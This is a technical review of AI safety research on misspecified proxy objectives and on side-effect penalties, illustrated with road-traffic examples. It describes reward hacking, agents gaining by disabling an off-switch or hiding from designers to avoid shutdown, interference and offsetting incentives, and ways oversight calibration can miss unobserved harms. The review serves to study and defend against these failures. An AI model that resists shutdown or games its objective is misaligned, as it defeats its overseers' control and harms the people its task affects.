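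Neth objects that the designer must be able to measure every attribute to score it when its turn comes, and must know its sensitivity, which depends on true utility. A designer who could do both would have little need for a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. The designer would then need only a sense of whether utility is rising or falling, though even that is hard to judge when effects are delayed or have other causes. Researchers faced both problems with congestion around London's low-traffic neighbourhoods.

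### Is the condition the right one?

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is a poor test of when a proxy fails. It is too weak because it shows only that harm would follow if some lower bound were low enough, and the real bound may not be. It is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If no state is worse than some level u, then the set of states worth at least u includes every state that satisfies the resource constraint. That set extends without limit toward smaller attributes, so it is not compact. Compressing utility onto a scale from 0 to 1 can also make a compact case fail the test, without changing which states people prefer.

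Neth proposes two conditions that depend only on people's preferences between states. Minimal Balance holds when every best state has some omitted attribute above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then cannot lead to a best state, although it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimizing the proxy must then lead to a state worse than the present.

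Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. The website at (3, 3, 5, 5) fails it because a state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, more than the initial 16. Yet optimization still lowers utility to 14.1, because it minimizes diversity and well-being together. Requiring only that every state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum be worse than the initial state would be enough.

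These results describe only the end of the process and don't specify how long it takes. A designer could benefit from an incomplete proxy for years before utility fell below its starting level.

### Proxies that count everything

Neth also points out that the model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which depend on a subset of the attributes. This corresponds to scope misspecification. A proxy can instead include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, or measure a different quantity that usually goes with the real goal, as average speed usually goes with short commutes. The first theorem extends to some proxies that measure a different quantity, because its proof doesn't use the assumption that people value what the proxy measures, but it does not extend to proxies with the wrong weights.

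Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define a tradeoff proxy as one that rises with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at different rates than people would. An optimizer with such a proxy will end on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the attributes are bounded, any point on this frontier is the unique optimum of some tradeoff proxy. A harmful tradeoff proxy therefore exists whenever the frontier contains a bad state.

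One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and is meant to increase both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both would still lead it to buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

How wrong the weights must be to cause harm depends on the case. On the website, a score that gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of the other attributes ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), with a utility of 19, which is better than the start. The weights must be wrong by a factor of seven before the site ends up no better than it began. But if revenue has 100 times the weight of each other attribute, the optimizer ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the result of leaving out two attributes. On roads, a smaller error can do harm. Counting each motorway minute twice in the ten-unit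 example would raise total travel time from 180 minutes to 207.

Cross and colleagues also study systems whose values match people's in all but a small share of states. In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction and can set them in four combinations. It values three of these exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. A designer who tolerated disagreement about one state in four might approve this system.

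These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call some of their own constructions unnatural. To estimate the likelihood, researchers would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues still see a reason to limit how hard a system optimizes, for example by having it choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best.

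### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system about people's preferences to make a fixed objective safe. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of people's preferences. Such a policy is usually useless but harmless. The second is the value achieved by a system that understands the world but optimizes an unrelated objective, which they expect to be much lower.

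In simplified notation, the information I that the proxy must contain about the true objective, in bits, satisfies

I ≥ (1/p) · [ a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ]

Here a is the safety threshold, and b is half a standard deviation above the value from optimizing an unrelated objective. The probability p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face, and p is the largest of these averages.

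The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The objective must in effect contain a list of safe outcomes, long enough that at least one will be attainable. The term in brackets is the information needed for each item on the list.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy to do. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding system might need terabytes of information per outcome, for millions or billions of outcomes. But to reach one terabyte per outcome with the same threshold, b would have to be smaller than 2 to the power of minus ten trillion. The result therefore depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured.

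It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives the system no information about the others. This is unrealistic for roads, where someone who knows that a 20-minute queue is bad can infer that a 21-minute queue is worse. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the requirement could remain just as large, but they still assume that the groups are independent of each other.

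They also show that even very little information can help if the system optimizes gently enough. Under a mild condition, for any positive limit on the information, some proxy and some level of optimization do better than the uninformed policy. In the website example, optimizing the incomplete score similarly helps up to (5, 5, 5, 5) but does harm if carried to the end. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the system learns, though they leave open when this would be enough.

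### The economic forerunner

Economists studied the same problem long before, with employees in place of AI systems. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their model, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

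If the employer can measure the first task accurately but not the second, the best reward per unit of the first task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task, and C is the worker's cost of effort. C₁₂ is how much more tiring the second task becomes when the worker does more of the first, and C₂₂ is how much more tiring it becomes when the worker does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the second task loses for each unit the first one gains. The formula has the same structure as the second-best toll, which subtracts the harm that diverted drivers do on the untolled road.

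The two tasks can also be complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. In that case, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher than B₁.

Sometimes it is best not to reward measurable performance at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care and helpfulness cannot. If the job is worthless without care, and punctuality and care compete for the contractor's attention, any bonus for punctuality makes the homeowner worse off than a fixed fee. This result assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus. An optimizer that only pursues its score would do nothing without one, so a designer cannot copy this solution by removing the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employers restrict competing activities or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and these suggestions transfer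 more easily.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the theory to AI systems and reach a milder conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their model, a fraction λ of the system's motivation comes from the score and the rest from the designer's real objective. Unscored qualities then receive too little effort, but not necessarily the minimum. On the website, a system with λ = 0.5 would end at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), the same state as with double weights. The site would end up worse than it started only if λ were above 6/7. Which conclusion applies therefore depends on whether training gives a system any concern for what the score omits.

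Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation covers a smaller share of what matters as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. This growth matters less if one test, such as checking whether the finished work is correct, covers many interactions at once.

### Which assumptions a road network meets

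Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem requires a strict trade-off. Once the optimizer has used all the spare resources, making an omitted attribute worse must always allow some improvement in a scored one. Two parallel roads with a fixed number of trips meet this condition, because moving a vehicle from the motorway to the local road speeds up the motorway and slows down the local road. In the ten-unit example, the agency emptied the motorway and made the local road as slow as it could be, as the theorem predicts.

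When two roads are part of the same trip, fewer trips speed up both, so the roads do not trade off in this way. The score instead trades off against the value of the trips that people give up.

Making the unmeasured part of a system worse can also stop improving the measured part. In the one-lane example from the Twin Cities, the stricter metering rate lengthened the ramp queues without improving the freeway, so an agency scored on freeway delay would have no reason to choose or avoid it.

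In the model, the optimizer can also move the world to any feasible state. A road agency can do this only if a quota or toll keeps diverted drivers from returning to the motorway. Public opposition can also limit how far the agency goes, as it did when Minnesota capped waits at ramp meters.

Of the model's assumptions, unlimited loss fits roads least well. A driver who expects a long enough delay will stay at home, so the loss from a planned trip can hardly exceed the trip's value. Someone already stuck in a queue or a patient waiting for an ambulance can lose more, but these losses are finite too. Delay formulas that grow without limit, like the one in the traffic-signal example, assume that drivers keep coming however long the wait. The simulated car on the ramp fits the assumption better, because its commute lengthens for as long as the simulation runs.

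Optimizing an incomplete score can do harm even when the possible loss is limited. In the ten-unit example, emptying the motorway nearly doubles total travel time. The example therefore meets the weaker version of Neth's balance condition, and an agency that could fully optimize its score would leave drivers worse off overall.

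## Impact measures and side-effect penalties

A designer could stop an optimizer from sacrificing what its score omits by holding every omitted attribute fixed, but designers usually don't have a list of those attributes. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on change. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions. An impact measure is a formula for how much one of those actions changes the world relative to a baseline, and a side-effect penalty subtracts that amount from the agent's reward. For example, a designer might reward a robot for carrying a box across a room and rely on the penalty to protect a vase in its path.

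### Baseline, deviation and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world and b is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty weight has to be low enough to allow side effects the task needs and high enough to prevent those it doesn't. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but an agent can walk around a vase. Suppose the omelette is worth 10 points and the broken eggs count as 2 units of deviation, while a shortcut that breaks the vase saves half a point and causes 1 unit. With any weight between 0.5 and 5, the agent makes the omelette and leaves the vase intact. If the shortcut saved 6 points, no single weight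 would work, because it would have to be above 6 to protect the vase and below 5 to allow the omelette.

### An AI system that might never have been switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a penalty for AI systems powerful enough to make a careless goal dangerous. A very capable system told to make paperclips might, for example, take over the world's resources to do so. They give the system the utility function

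U = u − μR

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight. They also put an upper limit on u, so that the system can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous number of paperclips.

Their baseline is the world in which nobody succeeds in switching the system on. To make that a real possibility, the signal that starts the system passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. Call the signal's arrival X. The designers then describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one combination of values, the impact is

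R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |

The formula compares probabilities because almost any action changes something by accident. If the system makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, the effect is large but nobody could have predicted it, so R stays small. The variables must be so numerous and diverse that the system can't gain much power without disturbing some of them, but they don't have to matter to anyone.

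However, the formula as it stands can miss a very large impact. Suppose that without the system, all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of 100 yes-or-no variables are equally likely. If the system takes control of 50 of the variables, no combination's probability rises above 2⁻⁵⁰, and R is less than one part in a quadrillion. Adding up the differences over all combinations would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula could work.

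Armstrong and Levinstein are more worried about the weight on the penalty, R. A designer could start with a weight so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful, but the last small reduction might take it from useless to dangerous. There may also be no safe weight, since even the news that the system had acted could affect economic policy or AI research. One solution is to leave the content of a single message out of R. The penalty then restrains every other route of influence, though the message can still be dangerous. Several low-impact systems could also have a large impact together, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer only what they call a patch for this problem.

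### Relative reachability counts lost options

Later proposals describe the world by what an agent could still do in it, so they don't need a set of measurements. A simple version penalizes the agent for making the baseline state harder to reach. It treats all irreversible actions alike, so an agent that has to break one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking the other ninety-nine.

Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the reachability of every state. The reachability of state y from state x is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. It is zero if the agent can never get there. (When outcomes are random, they use the expected value.) Relative reachability is then

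d(s; b) = average over all states y of max( reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. An action that doubles the distance to twenty steps reduces this to 0.82 and contributes 0.09 to the sum. An action that makes the state unreachable contributes the full 0.90. Breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one because it puts more states out of reach.

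Relative reachability takes the maximum of zero and each state's loss of reachability, so it counts only losses. If an action makes some states easier to reach, the gain neither adds to the penalty nor cancels a loss elsewhere.

### Attainable utility preservation counts changes in either direction

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could achieve each one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent's reward is

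r − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ is the weight. The denominator keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different environments.

Random goals can work because different goals tend to depend on the same things. A robot that breaks a factory machine becomes less able to make any product that requires it, so the penalty may protect the designer's true goal even if that goal isn't among the random ones. In one of the tests, five random goals were enough.

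The vertical bars mean that AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects its designers to switch it off can achieve much more by hiding from them than by doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also make it harder for the agent to bring about desirable change.

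### Three baselines on one conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice between these two measures. Suppose a robot works beside a conveyor belt in a restaurant. A vase on the belt will fall off the end and break unless the robot removes it, which earns the robot one point. The belt also carries a dish of sushi, which a diner will eat unless the robot takes it.

The vase is either intact or broken and the sushi is either uneaten or eaten, so there are four possible states. Nobody can reverse the breaking or the eating. All four states can be reached while both objects are whole, two can be reached when one object is gone, and only one when both are gone. The deviation between two situations is defined here as the share of the four states that can be reached from one situation but not the other. It counts both gains and losses of reachable states, and it doesn't discount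 states that take more steps to reach.

The starting-state baseline compares the result with the world when the robot began. The inaction baseline compares it with the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. The stepwise-inaction baseline compares the effects of each action with those of doing nothing at that moment, including where the belt will later take things, and adds up the differences.

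| What the robot does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rescues the vase and takes the sushi | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

With a weight of 1, the agent does best under the starting-state baseline by rescuing the vase and taking the diner's food, which earns one point with no penalty. Researchers call this behavior interference. The baseline counts every natural change as a side effect, so the agent gains by preventing other people's actions.

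Under the inaction baseline, the robot scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting its point and putting the vase back to be broken. An agent that undoes its own benefit like this to restore the baseline is offsetting. Only the stepwise baseline makes it best to rescue the vase and leave it safe, because putting it back counts as a second change.

A penalty that counted only losses would be zero for all four choices under the inaction baseline, so the robot would have no reason to put the vase back or leave the sushi alone. Uneaten sushi keeps more states possible, and the penalty wouldn't count the diner's lost meal.

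Doing nothing can be a harmful default. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, give the example of an agent driving a car, which under a stepwise baseline might take its hands off the wheel because that is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, a car whose driver stops steering will crash. Measured against a wrecked car, spilt coffee adds nothing to the penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to specify such a default for each task.

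### Effects that arrive later

A stepwise comparison can also miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline includes the broken vase. Researchers use inaction rollouts to catch such effects. They predict what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it skipped that action too.

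Turner and colleagues show that the original AUP formula, which has no rollouts, can penalize an agent too little for avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent can avoid shutdown by disabling a switch at either of two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the agent remains on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the difference is only 1. A rollout compares staying on with being off, which raises the difference to about 250.

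Rollouts solve only part of the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open its front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A rollout predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty as soon as it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, however, the default outcome is a broken vase. Closing the door therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and under a measure that counts changes in either direction, saving the vase would bring a second one.

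Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline because it prevents offsetting. In 2020, they instead recommended the ordinary inaction baseline, under which the agent closes the door, and proposed using the task reward to discourage harmful offsetting. If the robot at the conveyor belt earned its point for the vase being intact at the end, instead of for rescuing it, the robot would lose the point by putting the vase back. The designer must then specify which effects are part of the task, but not which side effects to avoid.

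### Rewarding the agent for leaving future tasks possible

The 2020 method treats side effects as a problem because somebody may later want to do something else in the same place. It gives the agent an extra reward for how well it could perform an unknown future task. On its own, this reward leads to interference. For example, the agent may stop a person from eating food because the food could be useful for a future task.

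Krakovna and colleagues formally define an agent as having an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed, some behaviour earns more than the default of doing nothing. In their simplest case, the world moves irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent prevents it, and each future task is to reach one of the two states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains by preventing the change unless the task of reaching the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching the first.

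To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the reward depends on the slower one. In simplified notation, the extra reward is

β · Σ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

where F(i) is the probability of task i, nᵢ is the number of steps the real agent would need, and nᵢ′ is the number the reference agent would need. If the diner eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never perform a task that needs it. That term is zero whatever the real agent does, so it gains nothing by taking the food. If the real agent breaks a vase, nᵢ becomes infinite for tasks that need the vase and the agent loses those terms.

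The real agent can never earn more than it would by matching the reference agent, which proves that it has no incentive to interfere when outcomes are certain. In that case the method also gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. Random events are harder to handle because both agents would have to face the same random outcome. If a visitor has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase, the real agent should accept the accident when it happens and avoid breaking the vase otherwise. The reference agent's visitor would therefore have to knock over the vase in exactly the same cases, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to arrange that outside a simulation.

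### Results in gridworlds

The first experiments used gridworlds, simulated rooms where an agent moves from square to square. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in three of them and scored the results from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best. Without a penalty, agents scored 0.8 in a sushi restaurant like the one above and 0.98 in a test of rescuing a vase. Relative reachability and AUP with the starting-state baseline reduced the sushi score to 0, and discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline reduced the vase score to 0. Both tests can therefore be used to detect harm caused by a badly designed penalty. A better-designed penalty could also improve behaviour, since every penalty with an inaction or stepwise-inaction baseline brought the sushi score close to 1.

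In the third test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route wedged the box permanently in a corner. Agents with no penalty, or with a penalty on the unreachability of the baseline state, scored 0. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline. The researchers chose each penalty's weight using the same score, which the agent couldn't see, so the results show what is possible with a well-chosen weight.

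Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, changing one part of AUP at a time. The table shows whether each agent achieved the best result.

| Penalty | Crate not wedged in a corner | Person not bumped | Off-switch left alone | No offsetting | No interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
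| AUP, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The failures mostly match the theory. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted changes in either direction, so the table is not evidence that random goals are a better way to measure impact than reachable states. The off-switch result for starting-state baselines is less secure, because every agent with that baseline left the switch alone when Krakovna and colleagues ran the test themselves.

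To test the future-tasks method, Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which an agent collects coins by moving boxes and can trap some of them permanently. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for keeping its starting state reachable lost that reward whatever it did, and trapped all the boxes. With two boxes, the future-tasks agent trapped none. With three, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an approximate version using a neural network caused 1.04 side effects per episode instead of 3.

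### SafeLife

Exact calculations like this become impractical in larger environments. Relative reachability, for example, compares every pair of states, and realistic environments have too many. Wainwright and Eckersley created SafeLife, a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on its reward.

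To score side effects, the benchmark compares the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. Some levels contain random growth, so it averages each pattern over 1,000 later states. It then calculates the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which measures how much would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley warn researchers not to train agents on this score, because the original problem arises when designers can't list the side effects.

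Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife with only one auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize that reward, then trained on the real task with the penalty, usually for another 3.9 million. The next table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

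| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, the penalty sometimes raised the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect it acted as a hint that helped the agent learn faster. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28 per cent. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the number of training levels grew.

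A much simpler method than AUP penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP when removing patterns and when building among many green cells, though it earned less reward. Side effects were fewer because almost nothing in those levels changed by itself. In levels with random growth, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

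### Whose options the penalty protects

AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent could do, so they protect other people only when those people need the same things as the agent, such as an unbroken machine. Turner and colleagues say that their SafeLife method does not model anyone else.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a case in which avoiding side effects conflicts with helping someone. They based it on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a valuable vat to save a drowning child. Their agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square and can smash vats on the way, some of which hold a trapped person. A side-effect penalty based on learned values discourages smashing, while a second term uses the same values to estimate how the agent would fare in the other person's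 position. The agent can make this estimate because it was itself trapped in vats during training.

In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside stood on the shortest route. An agent with only the task reward accidentally rescued the person 98.7 per cent of the time by smashing the vat. Adding the side-effect penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3 per cent. With both terms, the rate was 99.8 per cent. In the other three layouts with a trapped person, the agent almost never rescued the person with the penalty alone, but did so at least 99.5 per cent of the time with both terms.

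The results of combining the two terms are less impressive. In the layouts with a trapped person, adding the penalty to the term for other people's welfare hardly changed how many vats survived, and slightly reduced the number in one layout. The penalty helped when nobody was trapped. In the simplest such layout, 99 per cent of vats survived with both terms and under 1 per cent with the welfare term alone. The other person was also easy to model, because being stuck in a vat was as bad for the agent as for them.

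### Penalizing harm instead of change

Another approach is to ask whether the agent made things worse than the baseline, not just different. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call performance detrimental if its value is lower than that of a world with no agent deployed, and beneficial if it is higher. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but not catastrophic.

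Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the comparison to individuals. They define the harm rate of an action as the probability that a person does worse than under a reference action, and subtract it from the outcome:

outcome − β · P( outcome under the action < outcome under the reference )

In one illustration of a harm penalty, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the treatments leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. Second-stage surgery raises the average outcome by 0.25 per patient but harms half of them, so medication is the better choice at that stage if the penalty weight β is above 0.5. Unlike AUP, this method doesn't penalize the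 agent for improvements.

Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so Li and colleagues have to assume how strongly the two are correlated, and they recommend trying a range of values. If surgery is better by 1 on average and each outcome has a standard deviation of 2, their formula for normally distributed outcomes gives a harm rate of 36 per cent with no correlation and 13 per cent with a correlation of 0.9.

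### Adjusting the weight during use

All these methods need a weight on the penalty. In SafeLife, an AUP agent with a high enough weight stopped moving. A weight that is too low may fail later if the rewards at stake grow. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) shows that a fixed penalty is sufficient only if the agent's own rewards are bounded and the penalty is large enough to outweigh them. Otherwise the agent needs a veto, which removes harmful actions from its choices. The paper's veto relies on a fixed list of harms, so it doesn't cover unlisted effects, which impact measures are meant to restrain.

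Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, give every available action a score, and so does the agent. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is its own score, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. This has the form of AUP, except that the qᵢ can be any judgement and not only the agent's ability to achieve a goal. After each step, the method updates the weight:

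new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a full violation and 0 for none, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 5 per cent, one full violation raises the weight as much as 19 steps without a violation lower it.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The total excess of violations over the target equals the total change in λ divided by η. The weight can't rise forever, because above some threshold, λ̄, the agent always takes the default action, which Overman and Bayati assume causes no loss. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over T steps is therefore at most

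α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / T

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose, but the limit takes many steps to become useful. With a threshold of 1, a starting weight of 0 and η = 0.1, it is 11 percentage points above the target after 100 steps and 0.1 points above it after 10,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on language-model agents playing text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each checking for a different kind of wrongdoing. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

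| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to their targets in both tests. In the first, the 15 per cent setting cut violations by about two fifths with no loss of reward. In the second, which used software-engineering tasks, looser targets let the agent complete more of them.

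The experiment is better evidence about the calibration than about unlisted side effects. Separate calls to Sonnet judged what counted as a violation, and the default in each situation was the action with the fewest violations. A designer with such a detector could have avoided every violation it recognized by choosing the highest-reward action among those with the fewest. The guarantee also requires someone to observe the loss after each step, or to receive an unbiased estimate of it or a report of it within a limited delay. If the loss omits a kind of harm, the controller will lower the weight as though the agent were behaving safely. Overman and Bayati add that a long-run average is a poor safeguard against very rare catastrophes, since even one could be unacceptable.

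## Side-effect penalties compared with traffic engineers' remedies

In the ten-unit example, an agency scored on motorway minutes keeps diverting drivers until the motorway is empty. The example is simple enough to calculate how a side-effect penalty would change the agency's behaviour. The two-road calculations are illustrations, not published results, and the comparisons between the two fields are this report's own analysis unless a source is named.

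### A penalty on local-road delay

Without control, eight units of drivers use the motorway, two use the local road, and both trips take 18 minutes. Diverting d units shortens the motorway trip by d minutes and lengthens the local trip by 2d. If the penalty is λ for each minute added to the local trip, the agency minimizes

(18 − d) + λ · 2d

When the weight λ is below 0.5, the agency diverts all eight units, and total travel time rises from 180 to 340 minutes. When λ is above 0.5, it diverts none. At exactly 0.5, it is indifferent between all amounts from zero to eight, so no weight reliably leads it to the system optimum, where d is 0.67.

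Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a designer who lowers the weight in steps may skip the useful values. Starting at 1 and going down in steps of 0.2, the designer would see no diversion at 0.6 and an empty motorway at 0.4.

Squaring the added minutes removes the jump. The agency then minimizes (18 − d) + λ · (2d)², which gives d = 1/(8λ).

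| Weight λ | Units diverted | Minutes on the local road | Total minutes, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 23 | 188.8 |
| 0.094 | 1.33 | 20.7 | 180 |
| 0.19 | 0.67 | 19.3 | 178.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 18.5 | 179.2 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 18.25 | 179.5 |

Only a weight of 0.19 reaches the optimum, but any weight above 0.094 saves some time, so setting the weight too high is much safer than setting it too low. A cap on the local trip time reaches the optimum directly. An agency that must keep that trip at or below 19.33 minutes will divert 0.67 units of drivers, the most the cap allows.

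To set either the weight or the cap correctly, the agency has to know how the local road responds to traffic. Suppose the local trip took 10 + 4·x₂ minutes instead of 14 + 2·x₂. Without control, the road would still carry two units and take 18 minutes, so the agency could not tell which formula was right from one count and one timing. But the external cost would be 8 on both roads, and any diversion would raise the total, so the right cap would be 18 minutes.

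### Caps and fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers of neural networks should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for any requirement that is not negotiable. In their simplest example, a program minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x ≈ 0.52. Minimizing cos x + c · sin x never gives this answer. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which exceeds the limit, and when c is above 1, it is at 0, where cos x is largest. In the two-road example, the optimum at least ties for best when λ is 0.5, but here the trade-off curve is concave, so the right answer doesn't even tie at any value of c.

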